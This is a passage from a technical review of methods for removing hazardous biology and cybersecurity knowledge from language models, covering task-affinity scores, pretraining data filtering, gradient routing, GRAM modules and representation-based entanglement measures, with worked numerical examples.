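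| Score | Correlation, all pairs | Rank correlation | Best partner found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance in a hierarchy of tasks | 0.08 | 0.20 | 2 of 5 |
| Reliance on the same parts of the image | 0.08 | 0.27 | 1 of 5 |
| Similarity of representations | −0.15 | 0.20 | 1 of 5 |
| Label injection | 0.47 | 0.47 | 4 of 5 |
| Gradient cosine | −0.08 | 0.40 | 1 of 5 |
| Lookahead score | −0.02 | 0.27 | 0 of 5 |

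Label injection, which Azorin and colleagues introduced, did best. It gives a network the correct answers to one task as an extra input and measures how much better the network learns another. It also takes the most compute, because it requires training a new network for every ordered pair of tasks. Bodies of text have no labels to inject, but a developer could try something similar by placing virology text in a model's prompt and measuring how far the loss on enhancement text falls.

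Gradient cosine is the same in both directions, so it could not capture how lopsided the real gains were. Edge detection improved by 78% when the network also learned surface orientation, while surface orientation improved by only 2% when paired with edges. The lookahead score can differ by direction, but it was still a poor guide to partners for edge detection. Keypoint detection scored highest, with more than twice the affinity of surface orientation, yet training with keypoints made edge detection 9% worse. The lookahead score's correlation with the actual gains was 0.97 for depth estimation and −0.66 for edge detection. Each correlation is based on only four partner tasks, so neither is very reliable.

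Some of the mismatch may come from how Azorin and colleagues define the gain. Each single-task network had half the capacity of a paired one, so a task could appear to benefit from its partner when it was benefiting from the larger network. But that would not explain why the scores were so poor at ranking partners for the same task.

Ayman and colleagues found somewhat better correlations with real pairwise gains on four other datasets. The last column is their small-step score before any correction.

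| Dataset | Lookahead score | Grad-TAE | Small-step score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facial attributes | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.32 |
| Temperature series | 0.43 | −0.27 | 0.47 |
| Types of molecule | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Public transport demand | 0.10 | −0.22 | 0.36 |

For whole groups of tasks, the lookahead score's correlations with the actual gains ranged from 0.05 to 0.47, so even the highest accounts for less than a quarter of the variation in gains. ETAP, which corrects its predictions against real results, did much better. Its correlations ranged from 0.40 to 0.77 after the researchers had measured the gains for five groups, and from 0.45 to 0.84 after ten. A developer could similarly do a few real unlearning runs and use the results to calibrate a score for the rest.

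Which tasks train best together also depends on the training setup. Fifty and colleagues trained networks on all 511 groups of facial attributes at different settings. Groups chosen at double the learning rate were 1.2% to 3.2% less accurate at the original rate than the best groups for that rate. Fifty and colleagues also warn against reading high affinity as a sign that two tasks are similar.

### Training together and removing afterwards

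Even a perfect predictor of gains from joint training would not show whether unlearning can remove one of the subjects. The gain is measured by comparing a model trained on both subjects with a model trained on one, whereas unlearning changes the weights of a model already trained on both.

Two subjects can gain little or nothing from joint training and still be hard to separate. Papers on virology and papers on enhancing viruses might both explain how viruses copy their genetic material, in enough detail that a model could learn it from either. Training on both sets would then hardly improve the model's knowledge of virology over training on one. But the model would probably store the explanation only once, so unlearning the enhancement papers could also damage what the model knows about virology.

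Affinity between subjects can also fall during training. Early on, enhancement papers might help a model with virology by teaching it laboratory vocabulary. Once the model has read thousands of virology papers, it no longer depends on the enhancement papers for that vocabulary, and a careful unlearning method might remove what is specific to them with little harm to its knowledge of virology. Fifty and colleagues saw something similar in their vision networks, where every task helped every other by a similar amount at the start of training and differences emerged later.

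Dolgova and Stich's comparison with a retrained model separates the benefit of joint training from the damage caused by a reversed step. In the worked example, one reversed step raised the virology loss from 2.00 to 2.30. If a model retrained without the enhancement papers would have a virology loss of 2.02, then virology gained only 0.02 from joint training, and the other 0.28 is damage that retraining would have avoided. A score could therefore predict the gain from joint training perfectly and still fail to predict the damage.

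Measuring affinity is also difficult for a developer with a finished model. Fifty and colleagues average affinity over a whole training run, and their task groups were worse when they used only the final quarter of the run.

Research on ordinary fine-tuning suggests that gradients measured in a finished language model can be poor predictors of the damage fine-tuning does. Jin and Ren (2024), in *Demystifying Language Model Forgetting with Low-rank Example Associations*, fine-tuned models on one new task at a time and measured how much the loss rose on documents from their original training data. In OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion weights, the rise had a correlation of only 0.061 with the dot product of the gradients on the new task and the document. Replacing the new task's gradient with the total weight change from fine-tuning gave a correlation of −0.003. Because this second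 version uses the real weight change, the weak correlation can't result from estimating the direction of that change from one step. Curvature is a likelier explanation. However, scores for single documents are noisy, and averages over whole subjects might predict the damage better.

Records of past damage were much more informative. Jin and Ren put the measured losses in a table with one row per new task and one column per document. Multiplying two numbers, one for how much harm a task does and one for how fragile a document is, accounted for over half the variation in the OLMo models. If unlearning behaves similarly, some benign subjects will be damaged whichever hazardous subject the developer removes, and an affinity score is useful only if it predicts the damage better than those two numbers do.

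### What each direction would tell a developer

A high affinity of pathogen enhancement onto virology would suggest that unlearning enhancement may damage vaccine work, at least with methods such as gradient ascent. The developer could respond by narrowing the forget set or testing RMU, whose steps follow a different gradient. A low affinity would be much weaker evidence of safety, since curvature can hide damage. A negative affinity, where learning about enhancement makes the model worse at virology, would suggest that the first unlearning steps might improve its virology.

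If virology has a high affinity onto enhancement, the forgetting may not last. The retain term in gradient difference would also work against the forget term, because each step that protects virology would restore some knowledge of enhancement. For a developer considering data filtering, a high affinity suggests that a model might learn some of the hazardous knowledge from virology papers alone, but the developer would have to train such a model to test what it can do.

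If affinity were high only from virology onto enhancement, the developer could expect unlearning enhancement to do little damage to the model's knowledge of virology, but to be easy to undo by later training on virology. If affinity were high only from enhancement onto virology, unlearning enhancement would damage knowledge of virology more, but later training on virology would be less likely to reverse the unlearning. Nobody seems to have tested these predictions yet.

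### The missing experiment

A literature search found no study that computes affinity between a hazardous subject and its benign neighbours in a language model and then compares that affinity with the damage unlearning does. Su and colleagues come closest, but they predict damage without gradients and work with Wikipedia topics. *GRACE* (2026) includes WMDP's biology questions in its tests, but it uses gradients to choose which texts to unlearn, not to predict damage.

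The experiment would need perhaps ten forget sets from biology and cybersecurity, each on one narrow subject, and a dozen benign subjects at varying distances from them. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (Ronchetti, 2026) pairs hazardous requests with benign ones that use the same vocabulary, such as exploiting a software flaw and checking the patch for it. Such pairs would control for format. Researchers without access to hazardous texts could start with harmless pairs. *Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts* (2024) includes tests that remove economics while keeping econometrics, law while keeping jurisprudence, and physics while keeping mathematics.

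Before any unlearning, the researchers would measure affinity in both directions for each pair, using ordinary and reversed steps at several learning rates. They would also record how well the model already knew each forget set, given what Kim and colleagues found about unfamiliar facts. They would then unlearn each forget set to the same level with gradient difference, NPO and RMU, and test the models on benign texts not used in training. Separate test texts matter because further training on the retain set can repair predictions for the retained examples without repairing them for similar new ones, as Dolgova and Stich prove for a simple classifier.

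Ten forget sets and twelve benign subjects give 120 pairs for each method, but pairs that share a forget set are not independent. Even with 30 independent pairs, an observed correlation of 0.5 would be compatible with a true value from about 0.17 to 0.73. The researchers should therefore hold out whole subjects when they test the predictions. Affinity would also have to predict better than both text similarity and the simple prediction from harm and fragility.

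To test the other direction, the researchers would fine-tune each model on the benign subject after unlearning and measure how much of the hazardous knowledge returned. If the affinity of virology onto enhancement means what it appears to, hazardous knowledge should return most in the pairs with the highest scores, and more than it does after the same amount of training on an unrelated subject.

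## Keeping hazardous knowledge separate during training

Training a model without the hazardous texts and testing what it can do is the most direct way to find out how separable two subjects are. This takes far more compute than measuring a gradient, but the results are the nearest thing to a ground truth for checking scores that need less compute. They show how well a model does on the hazardous subject after learning from benign texts alone, and how much benign ability depends on the hazardous texts. Some researchers instead train on all the texts but confine the effects of the hazardous ones to weights they can later delete.

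### Leaving hazardous texts out

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, with and without a filter for the kind of biology that WMDP tests. They used a language model to list suspicious terms from WMDP's biology papers. According to EleutherAI's blog post on the project, also titled *Deep Ignorance*, the list has about 6,000 terms and the training data has over 400 million documents. The strong filter discarded every document with two or more of the terms, which was 8.4% of documents in the main phase of training and 9.4% in a shorter final phase. The weak filter differed only in the final phase, where it used a small classifier to recheck suspicious documents and discarded 5.0% of that phase's documents.

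The filtered models did no better than chance on WMDP's biology questions when they had to complete the answer without seeing the options. Filtering lowered accuracy less when they could see the options. This may be because models learn general tricks for multiple-choice tests, which is how O'Brien and colleagues explain a similar gap in another experiment. They saw no loss of ability outside biology. They also describe the effect of filtering on general ability as minor, and their general tests included MMLU's questions on biology, virology and medical genetics. However, exam questions only partly test the adjacent knowledge a vaccine developer needs, and a rule that discards any document with two suspicious terms probably discards a good deal of ordinary virology.

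The filtered models also still lacked the hazardous knowledge after 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of biology papers. But they answered well when the researchers put the relevant abstract in the prompt. Filtering had kept specific facts out of the models without removing their ability to use such facts. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise scientific knowledge because that knowledge comes from a small share of the documents, whereas a tendency such as toxicity doesn't depend on precise facts. O'Brien has also warned that aggressive filtering may work for a time but will stop working as models become more capable.

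In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) report a smaller effect from a filter they built at Anthropic to remove information on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A classifier scored each document for harmfulness, and the researchers discarded those above a threshold. Accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Since guessing gives 25%, the margin above chance fell by a third, from 8.7 points to 5.8. At that threshold they found no significant drop on any benign test, including MMLU's chemistry and biology questions. When they filtered more aggressively, accuracy fell more on those chemistry and biology questions than on the other benign tests.

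The remaining 5.8 points are an upper limit on what benign texts taught the model, because hazardous documents that the filter missed also contributed. Classifying documents proved difficult. The classifier that did best on test documents that the researchers had generated was a large model with written instructions. But when they added it to the filter as a second check, the model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on hazardous questions than the one trained on all the data. The experiment is also a weak test of separability, because the model trained on all the data scored only 8.7 points above chance and so had little hazardous knowledge to remove.

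The two studies may differ partly because the researchers separated hazardous from benign texts differently. A broader filter removes more of what an attacker needs but also more related knowledge, so what a model learns from benign texts depends on which texts the developer counts as benign.

### Routing gradients to chosen weights

With gradient routing, a model trains on every text, but each text can change only certain weights. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, leave the model's predictions and the loss as they are. When the training program works backward through the network to compute the gradient, it multiplies the gradient by a mask that depends on the text. In the simplest version, a training step on text $x$ is

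$$w_{\text{new}} = w - \eta\; m(x) \odot g(x)$$

where $m(x)$ is a list of ones and zeros and $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. Suppose a model has two weights, the gradient on a hazardous text is $(3, 4)$ and the mask for such texts is $(0, 1)$. The step changes the second weight by $-4\eta$ and leaves the first alone. The model still uses both weights to predict the text, so the second weight has to learn only what the first doesn't already supply. After training, the developer sets the second weight to zero. (Cloud and colleagues actually apply their masks to the gradient as it passes through the activations, so a mask in one layer also changes the gradient that earlier layers receive.)

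For language models, the researchers add new neurons before training, route hazardous text to them, delete them afterwards, and repair the damage with a little training on benign text. In their largest test, on a model with 0.7 billion weights, they routed 20 words, including "virus", "DNA", "antibodies" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting the neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on WMDP's biology papers and by even more, 1.94, on general web text. The researchers then trained the model briefly on web text to repair it, and on two of the biology papers to see whether the knowledge came back. Afterwards, the loss was still 0.18 higher than before the deletion on the biology papers and 0.03 higher on web text.

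When Cloud and colleagues left the 20 words out of the calculation, the rise on the biology papers was still 0.17, so the neurons held more than those words. But "vaccine" was on the list and none of the tests covered adjacent knowledge, so a vaccine developer would learn little from this result about how much the method harms useful knowledge. Cloud and colleagues write that removing one ability may necessarily harm others entangled with it, and that routing plausibly makes this trade-off more efficient.

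### Removing biology from a model of Wikipedia

Both filtering and routing need labels, and labels are often wrong. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, point out that the biology classifier in *Deep Ignorance* caught 98% of hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. They designed a form of gradient routing, Selective Gradient Masking, to work despite such errors.

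The method reserves a few neurons and attention heads (components that carry information between positions in a text) in every layer. On text labelled hazardous, it computes the gradient for the whole network but updates only the reserved weights. On text labelled benign, it switches the reserved weights off, so the model learns to work without them. On unlabelled text, it trains the whole network normally. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

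Shilov and colleagues trained models with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and treated biology as the subject to remove. They tested adjacent knowledge with articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment, and general knowledge with articles on culture, geography and history. For comparison, they trained one model with a weak filter, which removed the biology articles, and one with a strict filter, which also removed the adjacent articles. To make the losses easier to compare, they estimated how much compute an ordinary model would need to reach each one. A compute penalty of 38% means an ordinary model would reach the same loss with 62% of the compute.

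| Method | Penalty on biology | Penalty on adjacent subjects | Penalty on general subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| Selective Gradient Masking | 99% | 38% | 5% |

The filtered models did better than the ordinary one on general subjects because they spent the same compute on a narrower range of articles.

The weak filter directly measures how much benign knowledge is lost without the target texts, and the loss was small. When the strict filter also removed the adjacent articles, the penalty on biology rose by only one percentage point, so those articles had taught the model little that helped it predict biology. Larger models might learn more from them. Shilov and colleagues warn that frontier models could learn from the few hazardous examples that escape a filter.

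Selective Gradient Masking removed slightly more biology knowledge than the filters, but it harmed performance on adjacent subjects over five times as much as the weak filter did. Shilov and colleagues still judge it the better trade-off, because at any given loss on adjacent subjects it had a higher loss on biology than the filters. That comparison relies on filtered models from partway through training. A developer choosing among finished models might reasonably prefer the weak filter, unless removing the last few percent of biology knowledge mattered a great deal.

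The researchers also retrained each model on biology and counted the steps it needed to regain the ordinary model's loss. The model unlearned with RMU needed 50 steps, the weak filter 325, and both the strict filter and Selective Gradient Masking 350. RMU had therefore mostly suppressed the knowledge, while the other methods had largely kept it out of the weights that remained.

### Absorption of unlabelled text

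If a filter misses a hazardous text, the model learns from it as it would from any other. In a routed model, much of what the model learns from a missed text still goes into the reserved weights, an effect Cloud and colleagues call absorption. They propose that the labelled texts first build features in the reserved weights that are useful for the whole subject. These features then reduce the model's errors on unlabelled texts on that subject, which leaves less for the other weights to learn.

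A model with two weights shows how this could work. It predicts a number by adding a shared weight $a$ and a reserved weight $b$, and the right answer for every hazardous text is 1. With squared error, both weights have the gradient $2(a + b - 1)$, so training on unlabelled texts changes them equally. If labelled texts have already brought $b$ to 0.9 while $a$ stayed at 0, the unlabelled texts bring them to 0.95 and 0.05. Deleting $b$ then leaves a prediction of 0.05. With filtering there is no reserved weight, and the unlabelled texts bring $a$ to 1. In this example absorption depends on the labelled texts coming first. If the unlabelled texts came first, both weights would reach 0.5, and half the knowledge would survive the deletion.

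Cloud and colleagues saw something like absorption when they routed a single word, "California", to one dimension of a model's activations. After training, the words most closely aligned with that dimension included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", none of which they had routed. They saw no absorption in DEMix, which gives each subject its own module and runs only one at a time. This fits their explanation, because a module that is switched off can't reduce the model's error on an unlabelled text.

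Shilov and colleagues measured how much knowledge ends up outside the weights reserved for it. They trained a model on children's stories in English and Spanish, reserved some of its weights for Spanish, and left a fifth of the Spanish text (144 million tokens) unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had seen only 965,000 tokens of it. Leakage, the ratio of the second token count to the first, was therefore 0.7%. A filter that missed the same text would have a leakage of 100% by definition. Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights. However, Spanish is easy to separate from English because it has its own vocabulary, whereas virology shares most of its words with the rest of biology.

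Shilov and colleagues also looked for absorption in the gradients of a model trained with correct labels. Without masking, Spanish text produced much larger relative changes in the reserved weights than English text did, as expected if absorption was occurring. But the other weights had gradients of similar size for both languages, even though little Spanish leaked into them. The researchers suggest that the direction of the gradients matters as well as their size.

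### GRAM and the compute ratio

The Wikipedia model was poor at biology even before the researchers deleted anything, with a compute penalty of 85%, so it would be no use to a vetted laboratory. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) aimed for a model that has good knowledge of each hazardous subject until someone switches that knowledge off. Anthropic's post about an off switch describes their method, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM).

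GRAM adds a small module for each hazardous subject to every layer, next to that layer's ordinary neurons, which the paper calls the core. A layer's output is the sum

$$h_{\text{out}} = E_{\text{core}}(h_{\text{in}}) + \sum_i m_i\, E_i(h_{\text{in}})$$

where $h_{\text{in}}$ is the layer's input, $E_i$ is the module for subject $i$, and $m_i$ is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. On a batch of virology papers, the program switches on the virology module and always updates it. It also updates the shared weights some of the time, half the time in the main experiment. On a general batch it trains the shared weights, and one time in five it switches on a random module as well, so that the model learns to handle general text with modules on or off.

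Roland and colleagues report results as compute ratios. They train an ordinary model on all the data, record its loss on each subject about 100 times during training, and fit a smooth curve to these values. The compute ratio of another model is the fraction of the ordinary model's training at which the ordinary model had the same loss. With a simplified form of their curve, in which loss is proportional to $s^{-\alpha}$ after $s$ training steps, it is

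$$\text{CR} = \left(\frac{\ell_{\text{ordinary}}}{\ell}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

where $\ell_{\text{ordinary}}$ is the ordinary model's final loss and $\ell$ is the other model's loss.

Suppose the ordinary model finishes with a loss of 2.50 on virology papers, and GRAM has a loss of 2.75 with its virology module off. If $\alpha = 0.1$, the ratio is $(2.50/2.75)^{10} \approx 0.39$, so the ordinary model reached GRAM's loss after 39% of its training. A model learns the most general patterns first and specialized facts later, so this ratio isn't the share of knowledge that GRAM kept. If $\alpha$ were 0.05, the same two losses would give a ratio of 0.15, because the last small improvement takes more of the training when the curve is flatter.

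Their first experiment used children's stories sorted into 48 topics, four of which had modules. They compared GRAM with filtering and with MaxEnt, an unlearning method that makes a trained model's predictions on the forget set as uncertain as possible. The last column gives the ratio after further training on a small sample of the removed topics.

| Method | General stories | Kept topics | Removed topics | Removed topics after retraining |
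|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

The filtered models had seen no stories labelled with the removed topics and still reached a ratio of 0.78 on them. Most of what helps a model predict a story about aliens, such as grammar and the usual structure of a children's story, also appears in the other stories. A developer should therefore compare a removal method with 0.78 rather than zero, because any model that can predict English text will have a ratio above zero.

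Roland and colleagues also varied how often the topic stories could update the shared weights. When the stories never updated them, the ratios were 0.90 for general stories, 0.88 for kept topics and 0.69 for removed topics. When the stories always updated them, the ratios rose to 0.97, 1.04 and 0.89. These updates improved the model on all three groups, including the topics it was supposed to lose. The comparison directly measures the trade-off between isolating a topic and letting the rest of the model benefit from it.

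In the more realistic experiment, models with 800 million weights were trained on 16 billion tokens of web text, code and research papers. The four removable subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and code in Lisp, a less common programming language, with about 40 million tokens each. The general data included ordinary research papers, converted in the same way as the specialized ones, so that a model without the virology papers would still learn the format of a paper. This controls for shared formatting, which can distort gradient comparisons.

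Averaged over the subjects, GRAM and filtering had about the same ratios on general text, kept subjects and removed subjects. GRAM produced the five versions being compared in one training run, while filtering needed five. Adding LoRA adapters to a filtered model worked about as well, although the adapters interfered with one another when several were on at once. Retraining on about half a million tokens of a removed subject undid most of MaxEnt's effect. In a single smaller run, with 200 million weights, GRAM's ratio on the removed subjects was 0.69, so general text still accounted for much of the measured performance.

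However, each removable subject is a whole field. The virology module is trained on papers about vaccines as well as papers about enhancing viruses, so deleting it removes both kinds of knowledge. The experiment shows that virology separates fairly well from general text, but not whether the hazardous part of virology separates from the useful part. The Wikipedia experiment and the two filtering studies give more direct evidence about closely related benign knowledge, because they tested it separately.

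GRAM had a clear advantage over filtering when labels were missing. Roland and colleagues tested this by removing half the labels at random when training models with 400 million weights. Filtering treated unlabelled text as general text, while GRAM switched on every module and updated all the weights. On the removed subjects, the compute ratio was 0.60 with GRAM and 0.85 with filtering. On general data, it was 0.96 with GRAM and 0.99 with filtering. They attribute the advantage to absorption but haven't tested that explanation directly. A real classifier also wouldn't miss labels at random. It would be more likely to miss hazardous passages that look harmless, and those might not activate the right module.

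### Why the gap widens with scale

Roland and colleagues repeated the comparison at seven model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights, with more training data for larger models. They kept virology and removed the other three subjects. Performance on general text and virology stayed near that of an ordinary model of the same size, but the ratio on removed subjects fell as the models grew. This happened with filtering, GRAM and LoRA.

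They suggest that a small model improves on any subject mostly by learning general features of language, which it can also learn from other texts. A larger model masters those features and goes on to learn facts specific to the subject, which a filtered model cannot learn. Suppose a small ordinary model spends the first 80% of its training on the general features. A filtered model of the same size can match it up to that point, so the ratio is 0.8. If a larger model has learned those features after 40% of its training, the ratio for its filtered counterpart is 0.4.

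The falling ratio is encouraging for separability, but Roland and colleagues note in a blog post that larger models are still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms. A developer worried about what an attacker could do with the model would care about that absolute level. The removed knowledge also became harder to restore as the models grew, but the researchers retrained every model on the same half million tokens. That was a much smaller share of the training data for the largest models, so some of the extra resistance was to be expected.

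The evidence is weaker for the largest models. The two largest sizes had only one run each, and a change in how the program combined gradients made GRAM look unusually good on virology at 5 billion weights. Roland and colleagues have not checked whether the trend continues at frontier scale, or whether later training, such as teaching the model to follow instructions, would undo the separation.

Roland and colleagues also measured everything as loss, which averages over all the words in a text. In sample sentences they chose, switching off a module raised the loss mainly on specialized terms. If one word in ten is specialized and the loss on those words rises by 1.0, the average rises by only 0.1. The model could therefore lose much of its expertise with little change in the average, and it might still be able to help with a dangerous task even after a large change. They also share the concern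 in Anthropic's post that some abilities may be impossible to separate cleanly.

### How the wording of training texts affects unlearning

A developer who plans to use ordinary unlearning can also influence the result before training by changing how the texts present each fact. Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, fine-tuned models on facts about invented people, varying only how the training texts expressed those facts. They then unlearned some of the facts, either with gradient ascent or by training a copy of the model heavily on the forget set and subtracting the resulting weight change from the original.

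The researchers scored each run by the area under its trade-off curve, where 0.5 means that the model lost the facts to be kept as fast as the facts to be forgotten. When every fact had its own short text, the scores were generally around 0.6 or higher. When each training text was a paragraph that mixed the two kinds of facts, nearly all the scores fell to about 0.5, so unlearning was almost useless. The scores improved when each fact in a paragraph had its own sentence, and when the researchers removed all the facts in a paragraph instead of one or two.

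This is a clear case of incidental entanglement, because the facts don't depend on one another any more in a paragraph than in a list. Some of the entanglement a developer measures between vaccine research and viral enhancement could likewise come from papers that discuss both in the same passage. Rewriting those papers before training might make later unlearning less damaging, although a developer who could identify the hazardous sentences precisely enough to do this could simply delete them. Wu and colleagues reply that people often decide what a model should forget only after its release.

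Facts to be forgotten were also harder to remove when the training data stated each one in three different ways. Paraphrasing the facts to be kept helped them survive, and paraphrasing everything improved the overall trade-off between removing some facts and keeping others. Wu and colleagues think paraphrasing leads a model to store knowledge in a more structured way. Some of the effect might instead come from repetition, since three versions of a fact also give the model more text about it.

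The experiments covered only fine-tuned models and fictional facts, and it isn't clear whether the results extend to knowledge a model learns from thousands of papers during its main training. Still, the results are a reason for caution when comparing entanglement scores across models. Two models could have the same knowledge of virology but differ in how much of it unlearning would destroy, simply because they were trained on differently written texts.

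## Overlap in a model's internal representations

Researchers designed gradient routing to make knowledge easy to delete, but it can also help test the common assumption that ordinary unlearning does more damage when a model represents hazardous and benign subjects in similar ways. If so, unlearning a subject should do less damage to models that keep it more separate. Testing this requires a measure of overlap. The usual measures compare the activations a model produces for hazardous and benign texts, so a developer can compute them by running a finished model once on each text, without gradients or trial training steps.

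### The entanglement score

Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024), in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, run every training example through the model and record its representation $\phi$ just before the final layer. The forget set $F$ forms one cloud of points and the retain set $R$ forms another. Their entanglement score divides the spread within the two clouds by the distance between them:

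$$\text{ES} = \frac{\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{i \in R}\|\phi_i - \mu_R\|^2 + \frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{j \in F}\|\phi_j - \mu_F\|^2}{\frac{1}{2}\left(\|\mu_R - \mu\|^2 + \|\mu_F - \mu\|^2\right)}$$

Here $\mu_R$ and $\mu_F$ are the centres of the two clouds and $\mu$ is the centre of all the data. A higher score means more overlap.

Suppose the retain set has two points in the plane, $(-1, 0)$ and $(1, 0)$, and the forget set has two more, $(3, 0)$ and $(5, 0)$. Every point is at distance 1 from the centre of its own set, so each set has a spread of 1. The centre of all four points is $(2, 0)$, at a squared distance of 4 from each set's centre, so the score is $(1 + 1)/4 = 0.5$. If the forget points move to $(0, 0)$ and $(2, 0)$, the two sets interleave, the squared distance falls to 0.25, and the score rises to $2/0.25 = 8$.

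The score can change for reasons unrelated to shared knowledge. If the forget texts also had a different format, which shifted their points to $(0, 10)$ and $(2, 10)$, the score would fall from 8 to 0.08. The score also depends on the relative size of the sets. If the forget set is a share $f$ of the data, the denominator equals $\frac{1}{2}(f^2 + (1-f)^2)$ times the squared distance between the two centres. That factor is a quarter for sets of equal size and close to a half for a tiny forget set, so shrinking the forget set can nearly halve the score even if the centre and spread of each set stay the same.

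Using only the centres can also mislead. With retain points at $(-1, 0)$ and $(1, 0)$ and forget points at $(0, 3)$ and $(0, -3)$, the centres coincide and the score is infinite, even though the two sets are easy to tell apart. A forget set that mixed viral enhancement with exploit writing might have this problem, because its centre could fall among the benign texts. Tang and Khanna (2025) likewise object in *Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning* that the score assumes well-shaped clusters.

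Two other measures use all the points in each cloud, not just the centres. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares how similar points are within each cloud with how similar they are across the two clouds. It counts points as less similar the farther apart they are. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance that the points of one cloud would have to move to reproduce the other. In the last example, every point would have to move about 3.2, so the Wasserstein distance correctly shows that the sets are apart.

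However, gradients in the linear model described earlier interact through the dot product of two representations, which the distance between them doesn't fully capture. A retained example at $(1, 0)$ and a forgotten one at $(5, 0)$ are 4 apart, but they point in the same direction, so unlearning the second would disturb the first. Scaling every representation to length 1 solves this, since the squared distance between two such vectors is 2 minus twice their cosine similarity.

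Dolgova and Stich extend their analysis to several forgotten examples, using a simple classifier and an unlearning method that gives those examples random labels. Apart from an effect of weight decay, the disturbance to a retained example depends on the part of its representation that lies in the space spanned by the forgotten examples' representations. For example, if two forgotten examples have representations $(1, 0, 0)$ and $(0, 1, 0)$ and a retained one has $(0.6, 0.6, 0.53)$, its cosine with each is only 0.6, but its projection onto their plane has length 0.85. Comparing a vaccine paper with only the most similar hazardous paper could therefore understate how much unlearning would disturb what the model knows about the vaccine paper.

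### Varying the forget set

Zhao and colleagues were the first to test systematically whether entanglement makes unlearning harder. They trained image classifiers and ranked the training images by distance from the centre of all the data. They took forget sets of 3,000 images from different parts of the ranking. The images furthest from the centre had the lowest entanglement score.

On CIFAR-10, the three forget sets had scores of about 310, 1,077 and 1,612. Even at the lowest score, the two clouds overlap almost completely. With 45,000 training images in all, a score of 310 means that the distance between the clouds' centres is about 12% of the typical distance from an image to the centre of its own cloud. At a score of 1,612, it is about 5%.

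Zhao and colleagues scored each unlearned model by comparing it with a retrained one. They took the gap in accuracy between the two models on the forget set, the retain set and new images, subtracted each gap from 1, and multiplied the three results. A perfect match scores 1, and gaps of five percentage points on all three give a score of about 0.86. The table gives some of the CIFAR-10 results.

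| Method | Low entanglement | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 0.944 | 0.928 | 0.759 |
| Further training on the retain set | 0.952 | 0.923 | 0.908 |
| Gradient difference | 0.941 | 0.920 | 0.800 |
| Random labels | 0.767 | 0.663 | 0.443 |
| Random labels, selected weights only (SalUn) | 0.783 | 0.656 | 0.618 |

Every method did worse as entanglement rose, and the same happened with two other image collections. The cause remains open, however, because the forget sets also differed in other ways, and the first row shows that this lowered the score even without unlearning. A retrained classifier correctly labelled 95% of the images in the low-entanglement set but only 77% of those in the high-entanglement set. The original classifier labelled them all correctly, so there was more to forget in the high-entanglement set. Its images were also more heavily memorized, meaning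 that the classifier's chance of labelling one correctly depended more on having trained on it. Average memorization rose from 0.08 to 0.39, out of a maximum of 1.

The results also don't clearly show that unlearning damages retained knowledge more as entanglement rises. Zhao and colleagues expected that erasing an entangled forget set would accidentally erase retained knowledge, and for some methods it did. On CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, further training on the retain set left accuracy on retained images at 99% with low entanglement and 93% with high entanglement. But on CIFAR-10, gradient difference kept that accuracy near 100% in both cases, and with SalUn it rose from 91% at low entanglement to almost 100% at high entanglement. SalUn's overall score fell mainly because it erased too much. Its model recognized only 41% of the forget images, while a retrained model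 would recognize 77%.

A developer who uses the entanglement score to compare very different forget sets could also easily misjudge which is harder to unlearn. Among three forget sets chosen by memorization, the most memorized images had the lowest score, about 14,700, but were the hardest for most methods to unlearn. The least memorized images scored about 21,100, some 68 times as high as the low-entanglement set in the table, yet gradient difference did slightly better on them than on that set (0.965 against 0.941).

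Zhao and colleagues checked their score against maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). The two measures agreed well on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100 they produced the same ranking, but MMD changed by less than 0.1% while the entanglement score quadrupled. MMD depends on how quickly its similarity function falls with distance, and the chosen rate may have suited one set of representations better than the other.

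### Varying the model

Wybitul and colleagues removed these differences between forget sets by using the same texts and unlearning methods throughout and changing only the model. Following the setup of Shilov and colleagues, they trained six language models, each with 254 million weights, on about 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia. The subject to remove was again biology, which made up 3.7% of the tokens. The adjacent subjects were the same (medicine, chemistry and the environment), and the remaining articles were the retain set.

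To separate biology from the rest, Wybitul and colleagues used Selective Gradient Masking, which lets biology articles update only a few reserved weights. They trained one model normally throughout. The others switched to masking for the last 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of training, or used it from the start. The masked steps were not scattered at random through training, because absorption would have separated biology substantially even in models with few of them. After training, they left the reserved weights in place and gave the unlearning methods no information about them.

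They then checked that the models differed. For each pair of subject groups, they averaged the last layer's activations over each of 1,024 test texts and scaled the resulting vectors to length 1. They compared the two groups' vectors using the entanglement score, MMD and a version of the Wasserstein distance that averages over 512 random directions. By all three measures, biology moved further from the other subjects as the share of masked training rose. The largest change came between 40% and 60%, so the models formed two groups of three.

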